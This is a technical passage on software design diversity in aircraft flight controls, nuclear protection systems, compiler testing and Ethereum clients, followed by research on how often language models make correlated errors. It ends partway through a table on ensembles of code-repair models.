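Boeing's engineers also had a technical argument. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) cites the university experiments in which separately developed programs contained similar errors. In Boeing's experience, the basic requirements were the most common source of error. That is a good reason to let programmers talk freely to the people who wrote the requirements, but isolated teams lose some of their isolation when they do so.

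The newspaper's explanation and Yeh's are compatible, but neither includes fault counts that would show whether Boeing's choice made the software better. The KFK reactor trial offers some support for the choice, since more than half of the faults left after acceptance testing came from the specification. But Boeing also gave up protection against ordinary programming mistakes. Some European software safety experts called for a detailed review of the single program before the aircraft carried passengers.

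The flight computers compared the rudder's reported position with the position they had ordered. On several early test flights, the reported position was about 2 degrees too far over, and the computers shut down all rudder control. According to The Seattle Times, the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail bent when the rudder moved. Boeing fixed the problem by allowing a larger difference between the two positions. Three separate teams with the same information about the tail could well have all set the limit too low.

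If all three flight computers fail, the 777 switches to a direct mode. Four separate electronic units, with mainly analogue circuits, then read the pilot's controls and drive the actuators without the main program. The pilot can also select this mode with a switch, which might be the only remedy if every flight computer issued the same wrong command. Cables still connect the cockpit to two spoilers and to the horizontal tail.

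The designs differ in the following ways:

| System | What differs | What is shared | What remains if the main computers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Program and company for the backup | Type of computer, basic flight requirements | A fifth computer, which the crew has to engage |
| A310 slats and flaps | Program and microprocessor | The function both programs perform | Backup procedures for landing |
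| A320 | Hardware, makers and functions of ELACs and SECs; programs in every channel | Aircraft requirements, specification language | SECs with simpler control, then mechanical controls |
| A330 and A340 | As on the A320, with different ways of producing code | Aircraft requirements, specification language | Secondary computers, then a separate backup |
| Boeing 777 | Processors and compilers in the three lanes | Requirements, source code, team | Mainly analogue units, with cables to a few surfaces |

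### Failures that reached every primary computer

The secondary Airbus computers have proved useful against hardware faults. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose and both ELACs stopped. They were supposed to work without cooling, but one batch contained a component that did not quite cover the specified temperature range. On an A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component blocked all three primary computers until a reset restored them.

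Traverse and colleagues report both cases as evidence that two types of computer are worth having. If Airbus had run different programs on identical computers from the faulty batch, the heat could still have stopped them all.

A shared requirement caused more trouble on Qantas flight 72. On 7 October 2008, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down. Passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling, and 12 people suffered serious injuries, according to lecture slides by Rushby (2009). The aircraft lost up to 650 feet, and a milder dive followed a few minutes later. In an early statement reproduced by Cousot (2009), the Australian investigators blamed random spikes in the data from one of the aircraft's three air data and inertial reference units.

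The investigators later worked out how the primary computers had come to use false data from one faulty unit. The aircraft has three angle-of-attack sensors, and the computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle of the three readings, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current one. This method handled a single short spike, but a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended was included in the average. The average then indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and the automatic protection pushed the nose down.

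A faulty unit produced the spikes, but the rule for handling them failed to filter them out. The rule was part of the design, so separate programs that implemented it correctly would have made the same mistake. Redundant computers and different code therefore could not prevent the first dive. After the second dive, the flight controls changed to a simpler mode without that protection, and there were no more dives.

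On China Airlines flight 202, by contrast, the primary computers stopped even though none of them had broken down. All three disconnected at almost the same time as the A330 touched down in Taipei on 14 June 2020. Ashmore and colleagues report that the crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked hard manually and stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

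The Taiwanese investigators traced the failure to the comparison between the command and monitor channels. At touchdown each channel switched from its in-flight rudder calculation to its ground calculation, but not at exactly the same time. The pilot was moving the rudder pedals, so for a moment the channels gave rudder orders that differed by more than the threshold. The first computer disconnected, and the other two, which ran the same software and were in the same situation, soon disconnected too.

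Bishop had described this problem, in which two correct calculations diverge because a program has to switch from one course of action to another. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without another known case. The secondary computers kept the control surfaces working in direct mode, so the aircraft remained controllable. They could not replace the missing braking functions, however, and the aircraft nearly ran off the runway.

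In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the crew, injuring several people. The autopilot stayed engaged and the loss of altitude was limited. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed, and that about 6,000 aircraft might be affected. In November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace or modify ELACs that ran a particular software version before the aircraft's next passenger flight. Most aircraft could return to an earlier version, while others needed new hardware.

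At that stage the agency described the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. If Airbus was right, radiation disturbed the hardware, and the newer software handled this less well than the older software. The agency did not report in the order that a SEC took over, so the event is weak evidence about the value of having a second type of computer.

Ashmore and colleagues had suggested running an old software version alongside the newest as a cheap way to get some diversity, unless the update fixes a safety problem. In this case, an aircraft with the earlier version in one ELAC would at least have had a computer without the suspect change.

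### The credit that regulators allow

If two different programs failed independently, a manufacturer could argue that each needed less testing. Regulators call this taking credit for dissimilar software. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, published in 2011 by the American aviation standards body RTCA, dissimilar programs usually provide extra protection on top of normal development and checking. As Ashmore and colleagues summarize the guidance, the amount of protection usually can't be measured, and any work completed before the programs become different can still introduce a common error. For example, a mistake in the shared requirements can end up in both programs.

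The previous edition, DO-178B, took much the same position. According to the US National Academies, a manufacturer that wanted to do less of the normally required work had to argue its case and get approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The guidance also warned that comparing programs can make the loss of a function more likely, either because the comparison detects real errors or because brief differences exceed its limits, as happened on China Airlines 202.

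Regulators do not require different programs either. Traverse and colleagues found no clear requirement that a system tolerate design faults, except where a manufacturer wants to reduce its development effort. Airbus develops its flight control software to the strictest level anyway, and Briere and colleagues state that the company does not use dissimilarity to reduce the effort it puts into software quality. Airbus takes no certification credit for the final backup behind its computers, according to slides for a talk by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2004), *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*.

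Airbus pays for several programs and for the full checking of each one, which is far from the savings that advocates of N-version programming hoped for in the 1980s. Boeing's single program also went through the normal approval process, but that process did not measure its probability of failure. When the FAA certified the 777, Mike DeWalt, its chief software expert, could confirm only that the developers had followed the agency's procedures. "To say the software is safe, I cannot tell you that," he told The Seattle Times.

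An American military handbook on airworthiness nevertheless includes a criterion that the probability of a common-mode failure be one in a billion, or another figure set by the buyer, and calls for fault trees and hazard analysis to verify it. Ashmore and colleagues found no detailed advice in the handbook on how to protect software from such failures, and no standard method anywhere for measuring how much protection a design provides.

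Airbus calculates probabilities for physical faults such as a broken circuit, but Briere and colleagues assess design faults only qualitatively. They do not multiply one program's failure probability by another's, although the strong reading of Avizienis's conjecture would allow it. Aircraft rely mainly on detecting disagreement and falling back on something simpler.

The fallback still has to be immune to whatever stopped the main computers. Engineers can argue for this more concretely than for general failure independence, because they can point to the component, function or program that the simpler system does without. A fallback works best when the main computers stop. On Qantas 72 they kept running and produced the same wrong command, and the crew brought the aircraft back under control within seconds.

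## What two programs can offer without assuming independence

If three programs failed independently, a manufacturer could measure each one's failure rate in a few months and multiply the rates to get a combined rate of less than one failure in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that no manufacturer can find out whether its programs fail independently.

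### A billion hours of testing

The direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the system until it fails. Butler and Finelli took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which on average runs for ten billion hours before it fails. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies side by side:

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
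| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. The usual requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, is ten times less strict and divides these times by ten, which still leaves them far too long. A single failure is also weak evidence. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would need to wait for three failures for a test to reject a good system only 5% of the time and accept one ten times worse only about 1% of the time. Under the stricter requirement, that would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

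Testers might instead track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% after five repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need about 17 repairs to reach one failure in a billion hours, even if it handled only one input a minute. Finding the last of those faults would take about 22 billion tests, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed.

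### Why multiplying measured rates proves nothing

Butler and Finelli then considered three versions that run once a second, each failing once in a million runs (p = 10⁻⁶). Each version fails about every 12 days, so testers can estimate its failure rate in a few months. If the versions fail independently, a majority fails with probability 3p², or three times in a trillion runs. An hour contains 3,600 runs, so the vote fails with probability 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about once in 10,000 years.

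If we don't assume independence, the same measurements are compatible with a wide range of failure rates for the vote. If the versions never fail together, the vote never fails. If every version failure coincides with exactly one other, the vote fails 1.5 times in a million runs, which is about a 0.5% chance in every hour. (Butler and Finelli use a looser upper limit of about 1%.) The few months of testing do not narrow this range, because they measured each version separately.

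Testers can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the versions fail together, but this requires the same waiting times given in the table. A vote fails whenever any two of its versions fail together, so a vote that fails less than once in a billion hours needs every pair to fail together less often than that.

Long testing without a coincident failure can even be misleading. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of revealing no coincident failures. Testers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

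Knight and Leveson could refute independence because their trios failed often enough to observe, on about 37 inputs in a million. No comparable experiment can confirm independence for a system that fails once in a billion hours. The models of 1985 and 1989 don't solve this problem, because somebody would have to measure their variance and covariance at the same tiny failure rates.

The argument applies only to extreme requirements. If a system is allowed to fail once in 10,000 uses, engineers can test the complete system, including the vote, without assuming anything about its parts. For the strictest requirements, Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers would have to choose between several versions and formal proof by extrapolating or by using non-experimental reasoning.

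### One channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offered a way to assess two programs together without assuming that they fail independently. The idea came from Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. Its target was a probability of no more than 0.001 of failing on a demand, which is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no faults at all.

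Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Regulators won't accept perfection as a certainty, but they might accept a probability for it, based on a simple design, extensive analysis and perhaps a formal proof. With A as the complex channel and B as the simple one, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
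2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how an imperfect B would behave. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails on every demand on which A fails. The system then fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, whatever the demand turns out to be. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A fails on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

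This gives the bound

**P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on the demand) × P(B is imperfect).**

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

An example shows why this product is valid while the product of two failure rates is not. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and A fails on a tenth of those and no others. B's developers have a 1 in 100 chance of writing a program that fails on every hard demand, and otherwise they write a perfect one.

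- A fails on a random demand with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- B fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- Multiplying these failure rates predicts that both fail once in ten million demands.
- In fact both fail if the demand is hard, A fails on it and B is imperfect. The probability is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 100,000 demands.

The product of the failure rates is a hundred times too low, because the same demands are hard for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby's product is exactly right here. It can be too high if an imperfect B handles some of the demands on which A fails, but it cannot be too low as long as the two probabilities are right.

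One failure in 100,000 demands is an average over the channels that B's developers might have produced. There is a 99% chance that the actual B is perfect, in which case the system never fails in this way. In the remaining 1% of cases, the system may be no better than A alone, failing once in 1,000 demands. The owners could not find out which system they have by running it for a few years.

The second channel, B, also adds unnecessary shutdowns. Either channel can shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong, and A cannot prevent B from doing so.

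### When the doubts are linked

Assessors do not know either probability exactly, and their doubts about one may be connected with their doubts about the other. If A fails in testing, they may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose some confidence in B as well. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly:

| Understanding of the requirements | P(A fails) | P(B is imperfect) | Product |
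|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Bad | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.0000361 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000181 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00001, but the average of the products is almost twice that. The difference is again a covariance, this time in the assessors' beliefs instead of in the difficulty of the inputs.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a link should arise only from something above both channels, such as shared equipment or a misunderstood requirement. Hard demands should not create one, they say, because a proof covers every demand equally. They therefore set aside a probability C that a common fault exists, and assume that the system is then certain to fail. The bound becomes

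**C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).**

With C = 0.00001 and the earlier figures for A and B, the system fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands. Much better channels would only halve this bound, because C would remain. If A failed once in 10,000 demands and B had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the product of these two probabilities would fall a thousandfold, to one in a hundred million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby thought that engineers could plausibly defend a much smaller C, but they chose 0.00001 partly because British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no lower figure for common-cause faults.

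Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo developed an alternative, which Littlewood and Rushby summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Assessors might be 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. No matter how these doubts are linked, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10%, so the assessors can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in a hundred million demands. This method doesn't need C, but it leaves a 15% doubt and sets no limit on how often the system might fail if a claim is wrong.

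The probability that B is imperfect is the hardest number here to support. Random testing can support a claim about A down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Rushby admitted that nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they had little idea what values assessors would arrive at. Checking a figure of 1 in 100 by counting would require hundreds of similar channels and some way of knowing which of them were perfect.

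### A proof of the wrong thing

A formal proof shows that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification is wrong, a proven program can still fail on every demand the mistake affects. Littlewood and Rushby therefore define perfection as the absence of critical failures, and treat a proof only as evidence for it. Assessors must judge separately whether the specification describes what safety requires.

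Their example is an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system judged healthier was responsible for sending the commands. Both had known faults. The one in charge calculated the right commands but could not send them to the pumps.

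Another device monitored the fuel levels separately and could warn the crew. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and under its rules they had not both failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy, which was in the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer. Even if each program had been proven correct against those requirements, the crew would still have been left without fuel or warning. They recommend that a simple monitor check something more closely tied to safety, such as whether each tank holds an acceptable amount of fuel.

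A proof may also cover only part of a program. The developers of CompCert, a compiler, proved most of its translation correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compared CompCert with other compilers and found faults in its unproved parts that made it produce wrong code without any warning.

### Comparing programs to find faults

Testers who compare programs can spend days investigating a disagreement, which a voter cannot do. William McKeeman of the Digital Equipment Corporation called this kind of comparison "differential testing". *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) explains that its main attraction is saving the work of providing an oracle. McKeeman generated C programs at random and gave each one to several compilers. One compiler rejected the harmless expression `1==1==1`, and another could not read a number with too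 many leading zeros.

Two correct C compilers can produce different results from the same program, because the C standard sometimes leaves the compiler a choice. A tester comparing compilers then wastes time on a false alarm. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, which generates C programs whose results do not depend on any of the 191 situations in which the standard leaves behaviour undefined or the 52 in which it lets the compiler choose. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If the checksum differs between two compilers, at least one of them has a fault.

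In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 faults. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a five-line function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. With three or more compilers, they used a majority vote to guess which one was wrong. A wrong guess would waste some of a developer's time, but no program would use the result of the vote.

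John Regehr, one of the Utah team, asked in 2010 whether compilers shared faults as the launch interceptor programs had. After about 300 reported faults, he had never seen two independent compilers give the same wrong result. He had half expected to, because compiler writers learn from the same textbooks and a subtle error in a standard algorithm might have spread to all of them. He thought the compilers failed differently because most of the faults lay deep in the optimizer, the part that makes code run faster. Each compiler represents programs there in its own way, and the problems have little to do with the wording of the C standard.

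Regehr's finding is encouraging for anyone comparing compilers, but it does not show that compilers fail independently. A checksum has a huge number of possible values, so two compilers that mistranslate the same program for different reasons will almost never print the same checksum. Two different wrong checksums are still a coincident failure, and Regehr did not report how often that happened. He also named some obscure parts of C that his group had not tested, where compilers might share faults.

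### Ethereum's clients

Ethereum uses separately written programs on a large scale. It is a public blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. Operators called validators put down a deposit and vote on each new block of transactions. Several teams write the software, called clients, to a common specification, and each validator chooses which client to run. The vote takes place across the whole network, so a client's weight in it depends on how many validators use it.

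A block becomes final, meaning the network will not reverse it, once validators holding two thirds of the total deposits have voted for it. If a client running on more than a third of the network fails, the remaining validators cannot finalize anything. If a client running on more than two thirds accepts an invalid block, its validators can finalize that block without the others.

On 4 December 2025 nearly all the computers running the Prysm client became overloaded. According to *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, these computers had received votes from validators that had fallen behind the rest of the network. To check such a vote, Prysm reconstructed an earlier state of the blockchain, and some computers attempted the same reconstruction more than 700 times at once. Over about four and a half hours the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and the share of validators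 taking part fell to 75%. That was still above the two thirds needed to finalize blocks, so the other clients kept finalizing them and users noticed little.

A similar fault in May 2023 had done more damage. Votes for old blocks overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku, and participation fell as low as 31%. The network stopped finalizing blocks for about 25 minutes on one day and for longer on the next. Prysm had only about a third of the network at the time, so its failure alone could not explain the drop. A third client, Lighthouse, kept going because it discarded these votes. Offchain Labs thought this was the better choice in the circumstances, but that it would have been harmful if the network had really split into rival chains. Having separate teams makes such differences in design possible but does not guarantee them.

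The network was also lucky in December 2025 that the client that failed was not Lighthouse. Having several clients helps much less when most people choose the same one, and Offchain Labs cited an estimate that Lighthouse by then had more than 56% of the network. The same fault in Lighthouse would have stopped finalization, and if its share grew past two thirds, a different fault could finalize an invalid chain.

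### Errors that every version shares

Two incidents on Ethereum's test networks in early 2025 show the difference between a wrong majority and a wrong consensus. On 24 February three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block on the Holesky network. All three had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that some clients had an all-zero address and others had the main network's address. These different mistakes led to the same failure on the same block.

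More than two thirds of the network ran one of these three clients, so the vote favoured the invalid block. Two other clients, Erigon and Reth, correctly rejected it. Developers found the cause within an hour, according to *The Pectra Holesky Incident* by Sigma Prime, the company behind Lighthouse, but the network then went a long time without finalizing blocks. The vote failed, but the disagreement between the clients still showed that something was wrong.

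On 5 March, the clients on the Sepolia network all failed in the same way, so they did not disagree. A new rule told them to treat every message from the deposit contract as a deposit, and to stop with an error if it did not have the right form. Unlike the main network's contract, Sepolia's also sent a second kind of message whenever somebody made a deposit. Van der Wijden (2025) explains in *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* that every client followed the rule, and none could complete a block that contained a deposit transaction. They produced empty blocks until the developers changed the clients to ignore the unexpected messages.

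Comparison can never reveal an error of this kind, because the programs agree. A reader asked Regehr whether his tests would miss a fault present in every compiler. He agreed that they would, and said he could only add more compilers and hope that one was right. He also gave an example in which the standard was being changed to match the compilers. As he read the 1999 C standard, it defined the remainder when the most negative integer is divided by −1, but most compilers treated the result as undefined.

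The developers on Sepolia found their error because the blocks were visibly empty and their own client printed error messages. If the rule had produced full blocks that recorded a deposit wrongly, every client would have approved them.

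## Why language models might make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to require several teams of programmers. A language model can now write them for far less money. It learns from a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2026) called N-version programming a great idea that had been expensive until language models arrived. He pointed to a project that had turned one 23,000-line specification into five programs, each in a different programming language. Two other engineers on the list doubted that models would make different mistakes.

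### The argument on the mailing list

Martyn Thomas (2026) recalled that Knight and Leveson had attributed common failures to people being taught in similar ways and so making the same oversights. He thought several language models might have a similar weakness, and wanted more research before anyone relied on them for safety. Nothing in Knight and Leveson's data suggested that particular lectures were to blame, but all their programmers were students at two American universities, so the experiment could not test the effect of a wider shared education.

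Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that people tend to make the same mistakes. Steve Tockey (2026) argued that programmers have probably not changed since, so most existing code contains those mistakes, and language models learn them from that code.

Jones replied that a buyer can choose how the models differ. Hiring programmers from different cultures is hard, but a buyer can easily combine a Chinese model with an American one, and the two will have learned mainly from different text. The buyer can also ask for each version in a different programming language.

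Tockey's argument explains why models would make human mistakes, but not why they would make them together more often than people do. Suppose that 60% of published programs leave out a necessary check. Two programmers who work separately and each omit it 60% of the time will both omit it 36% of the time. Two models that always write the most common form of the program will both omit it every time. If only 40% of published programs left out the check, the same two models would never omit it. The danger is that models will always make a mistake that programmers only often make. This would push the difficulty function towards 1 on inputs where most human-written programs fail, and towards 0 on inputs where most succeed.

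### How training could make models alike

There is some evidence that models' output varies less than the text they learn from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Wu and others, who found that one model's code varied less than the code in its training text. Changing the prompt or the settings that control randomness did not fix this.

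Gaps in the training text may matter as much as mistakes in it. Jones mentioned a C compiler, written by a language model, that handled correct programs very well and incorrect ones, which are rare in the training text, very badly. A second model trained on much the same code could easily have the same weakness.

Companies also train models on the output of other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones. They looked at test questions that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong even after training on correct answers. The models trained on the weaker model's answers got 42% of those questions right. This kind of training can evidently transfer particular pieces of knowledge, so it could transfer mistakes too.

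Buyers may not know that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of all questions). The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

After a model has learned from general text, its maker trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If makers use similar methods, their models may become more alike. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic study of markets for expert services, reports that Kuai and others traced dependence between model families to shared text, training on other models' output and similar later training. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave three small models further training with a common reinforcement learning method, and the average correlation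 between errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. (A correlation of 0 means that errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always coincide.) Accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%, so the training may have been too light to tell us much about the effects of the training that large companies do.

The case for shared mistakes is strongest when one model writes every version. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each answer is, and each run draws an answer at random. This closely matches Eckhardt and Lee's statistical model, in which versions fail independently on each input but share a difficulty function, which gives the probability of failure on that input. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern in 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Across all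 the questions, the errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, but they had almost no correlation after the average error on each question in a given run was subtracted.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues examined hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. Whenever two models got the same question wrong, the researchers checked whether both had chosen the same option.

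| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These figures describe similar failures, but they do not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. The chance level of 33% is also too low if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Suppose that 70% of wrong answers fall on one option and 15% on each of the other two. Two models that choose independently will agree on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5%, of the questions that both get wrong. Two people choosing this way would agree just as often, so much of the gap between 33% and 60% could come from the questions.

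Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for the fact that some wrong answers are especially tempting. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to a particular wrong answer. On average, agreement within pairs still exceeded the stricter chance level based on these estimates.

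They also tried to predict which pairs of models would share the most errors. They compressed samples of two models' writing together and counted the models as similar if the combined file was small, after adjusting for how often each character occurred. Agreement on wrong answers, where 0 is chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently might therefore help, but the relationship is modest and the least similar pairs still shared errors.

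### Better models, different makers

Goel and colleagues devised a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two good models will agree often simply by being right. Let c_obs be the average probability that two models choose the same option. Let c_exp be the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracy, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. The measure, called CAPA, is

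**CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).**

For example, suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so c_exp is 0.64 + 0.013, or 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347, or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and the study did not establish what caused the trend.

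Kim and colleagues found the same trend. On Helm, if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement on wrong answers was 13.5 percentage points higher. Having the same maker added only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy added 5.0 points, and having the same maker added 6.6.

Newer models also share many errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time.

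Wrong reference answers in the benchmarks may explain some of the rise in similarity with accuracy. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and that two judges each make real mistakes on 5% of pairs, independently. A judge who picks the better response is marked wrong whenever the reference answer is wrong. Each judge then appears to err on 7.7% of pairs, and both appear to err on 3.0%, five times as often as independence predicts. If the judges really erred on a third of pairs, the same wrong answers would make them appear to err together only about 3% more often than independence predicts. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of changing reference answers at random, but on ten weaker judges, for which it matters least.

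Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also compared models from the same and different makers. The following table gives correlations between errors:

| Source | More closely related | Less closely related |
|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Answers from one model: 0.91 | Different models: 0.59 |
| Chen, models of similar accuracy | Answers from one model: 0.80 | Different models: 0.42 |
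| Chen, mixed questions | Same maker: 0.53 | Different makers: 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Same maker: 0.40 | Different makers: 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three Gemini models: 0.40 | Leading models from different makers: 0.42 |

Using different models clearly helps compared with running one model repeatedly, but using different makers adds little.

Chen did not report separate figures for Chinese and American models, but the figures by maker still help test Jones's suggestion. Four of the 15 models came from Chinese companies, so nearly half of the pairs from different makers combined a Chinese model with a Western one. If those pairs had been uncorrelated on the mixed questions, the other pairs would have needed an average correlation of about 0.85 to produce the overall figure of 0.46, far higher than the correlation between models from the same maker. Mixing countries may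 reduce shared errors, but it cannot have come close to removing them in this comparison.

Most of these studies compare models with chance, but for N-version programming the useful comparison is with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. But the human range comes from earlier research, and these figures depend on the questions, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong. For programs, the better test is to run many versions on the same inputs, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus did when they repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents.

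### What pairs cannot tell a voter

Even an exact correlation for every pair of models does not determine how often a vote will fail. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, exactly as independence predicts. This can happen in two ways:

- All three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and each model is wrong alone on another quarter. The vote fails on 25% of questions.
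- None is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and each of the three pairs is wrong on another quarter. The vote fails on 75%.

Chen proved that pairwise figures are not enough to determine how often all the models fail together. On 63 hard programming problems, the best of 18 language models solved 52, and all 18 failed on five. The average correlation between pairs was only 0.27, and a standard statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted about a third as many problems that all 18 language models would fail. Five is a small number, but no vote or other way of choosing among the 18 programs could have solved those problems.

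The form of the question also affected whether models failed together. Chen gave models 79 science questions. With multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right, but every model failed the same ten when they had to write their own answers. Programming is more like writing an answer, because a model cannot pick the right program from a short list by luck.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. A common measure of such dependence is the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. This number describes how much the average of their votes varies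 and does not predict how often the majority is right.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best single model answered 90.5% correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

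### Ten models repairing programs

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) measured how well ten fairly small models complement one another. Each model proposed ten repairs for each of 525 faults from real Java projects. A fault counted as repaired if at least one proposal passed the project's tests. The best model repaired 112 faults, while the ten models together repaired 205, or 83% more.

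That comparison gives the group 100 attempts at each fault and the best model only ten. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues limited the group to ten proposals as well, the result depended on how they chose them:

| Ten proposals chosen from the group | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Those most similar to the other proposals | 22 or 25, depending on the measure of similarity |
| One from each model | 97 |
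| A varied selection, by the best of five measures | 167 |

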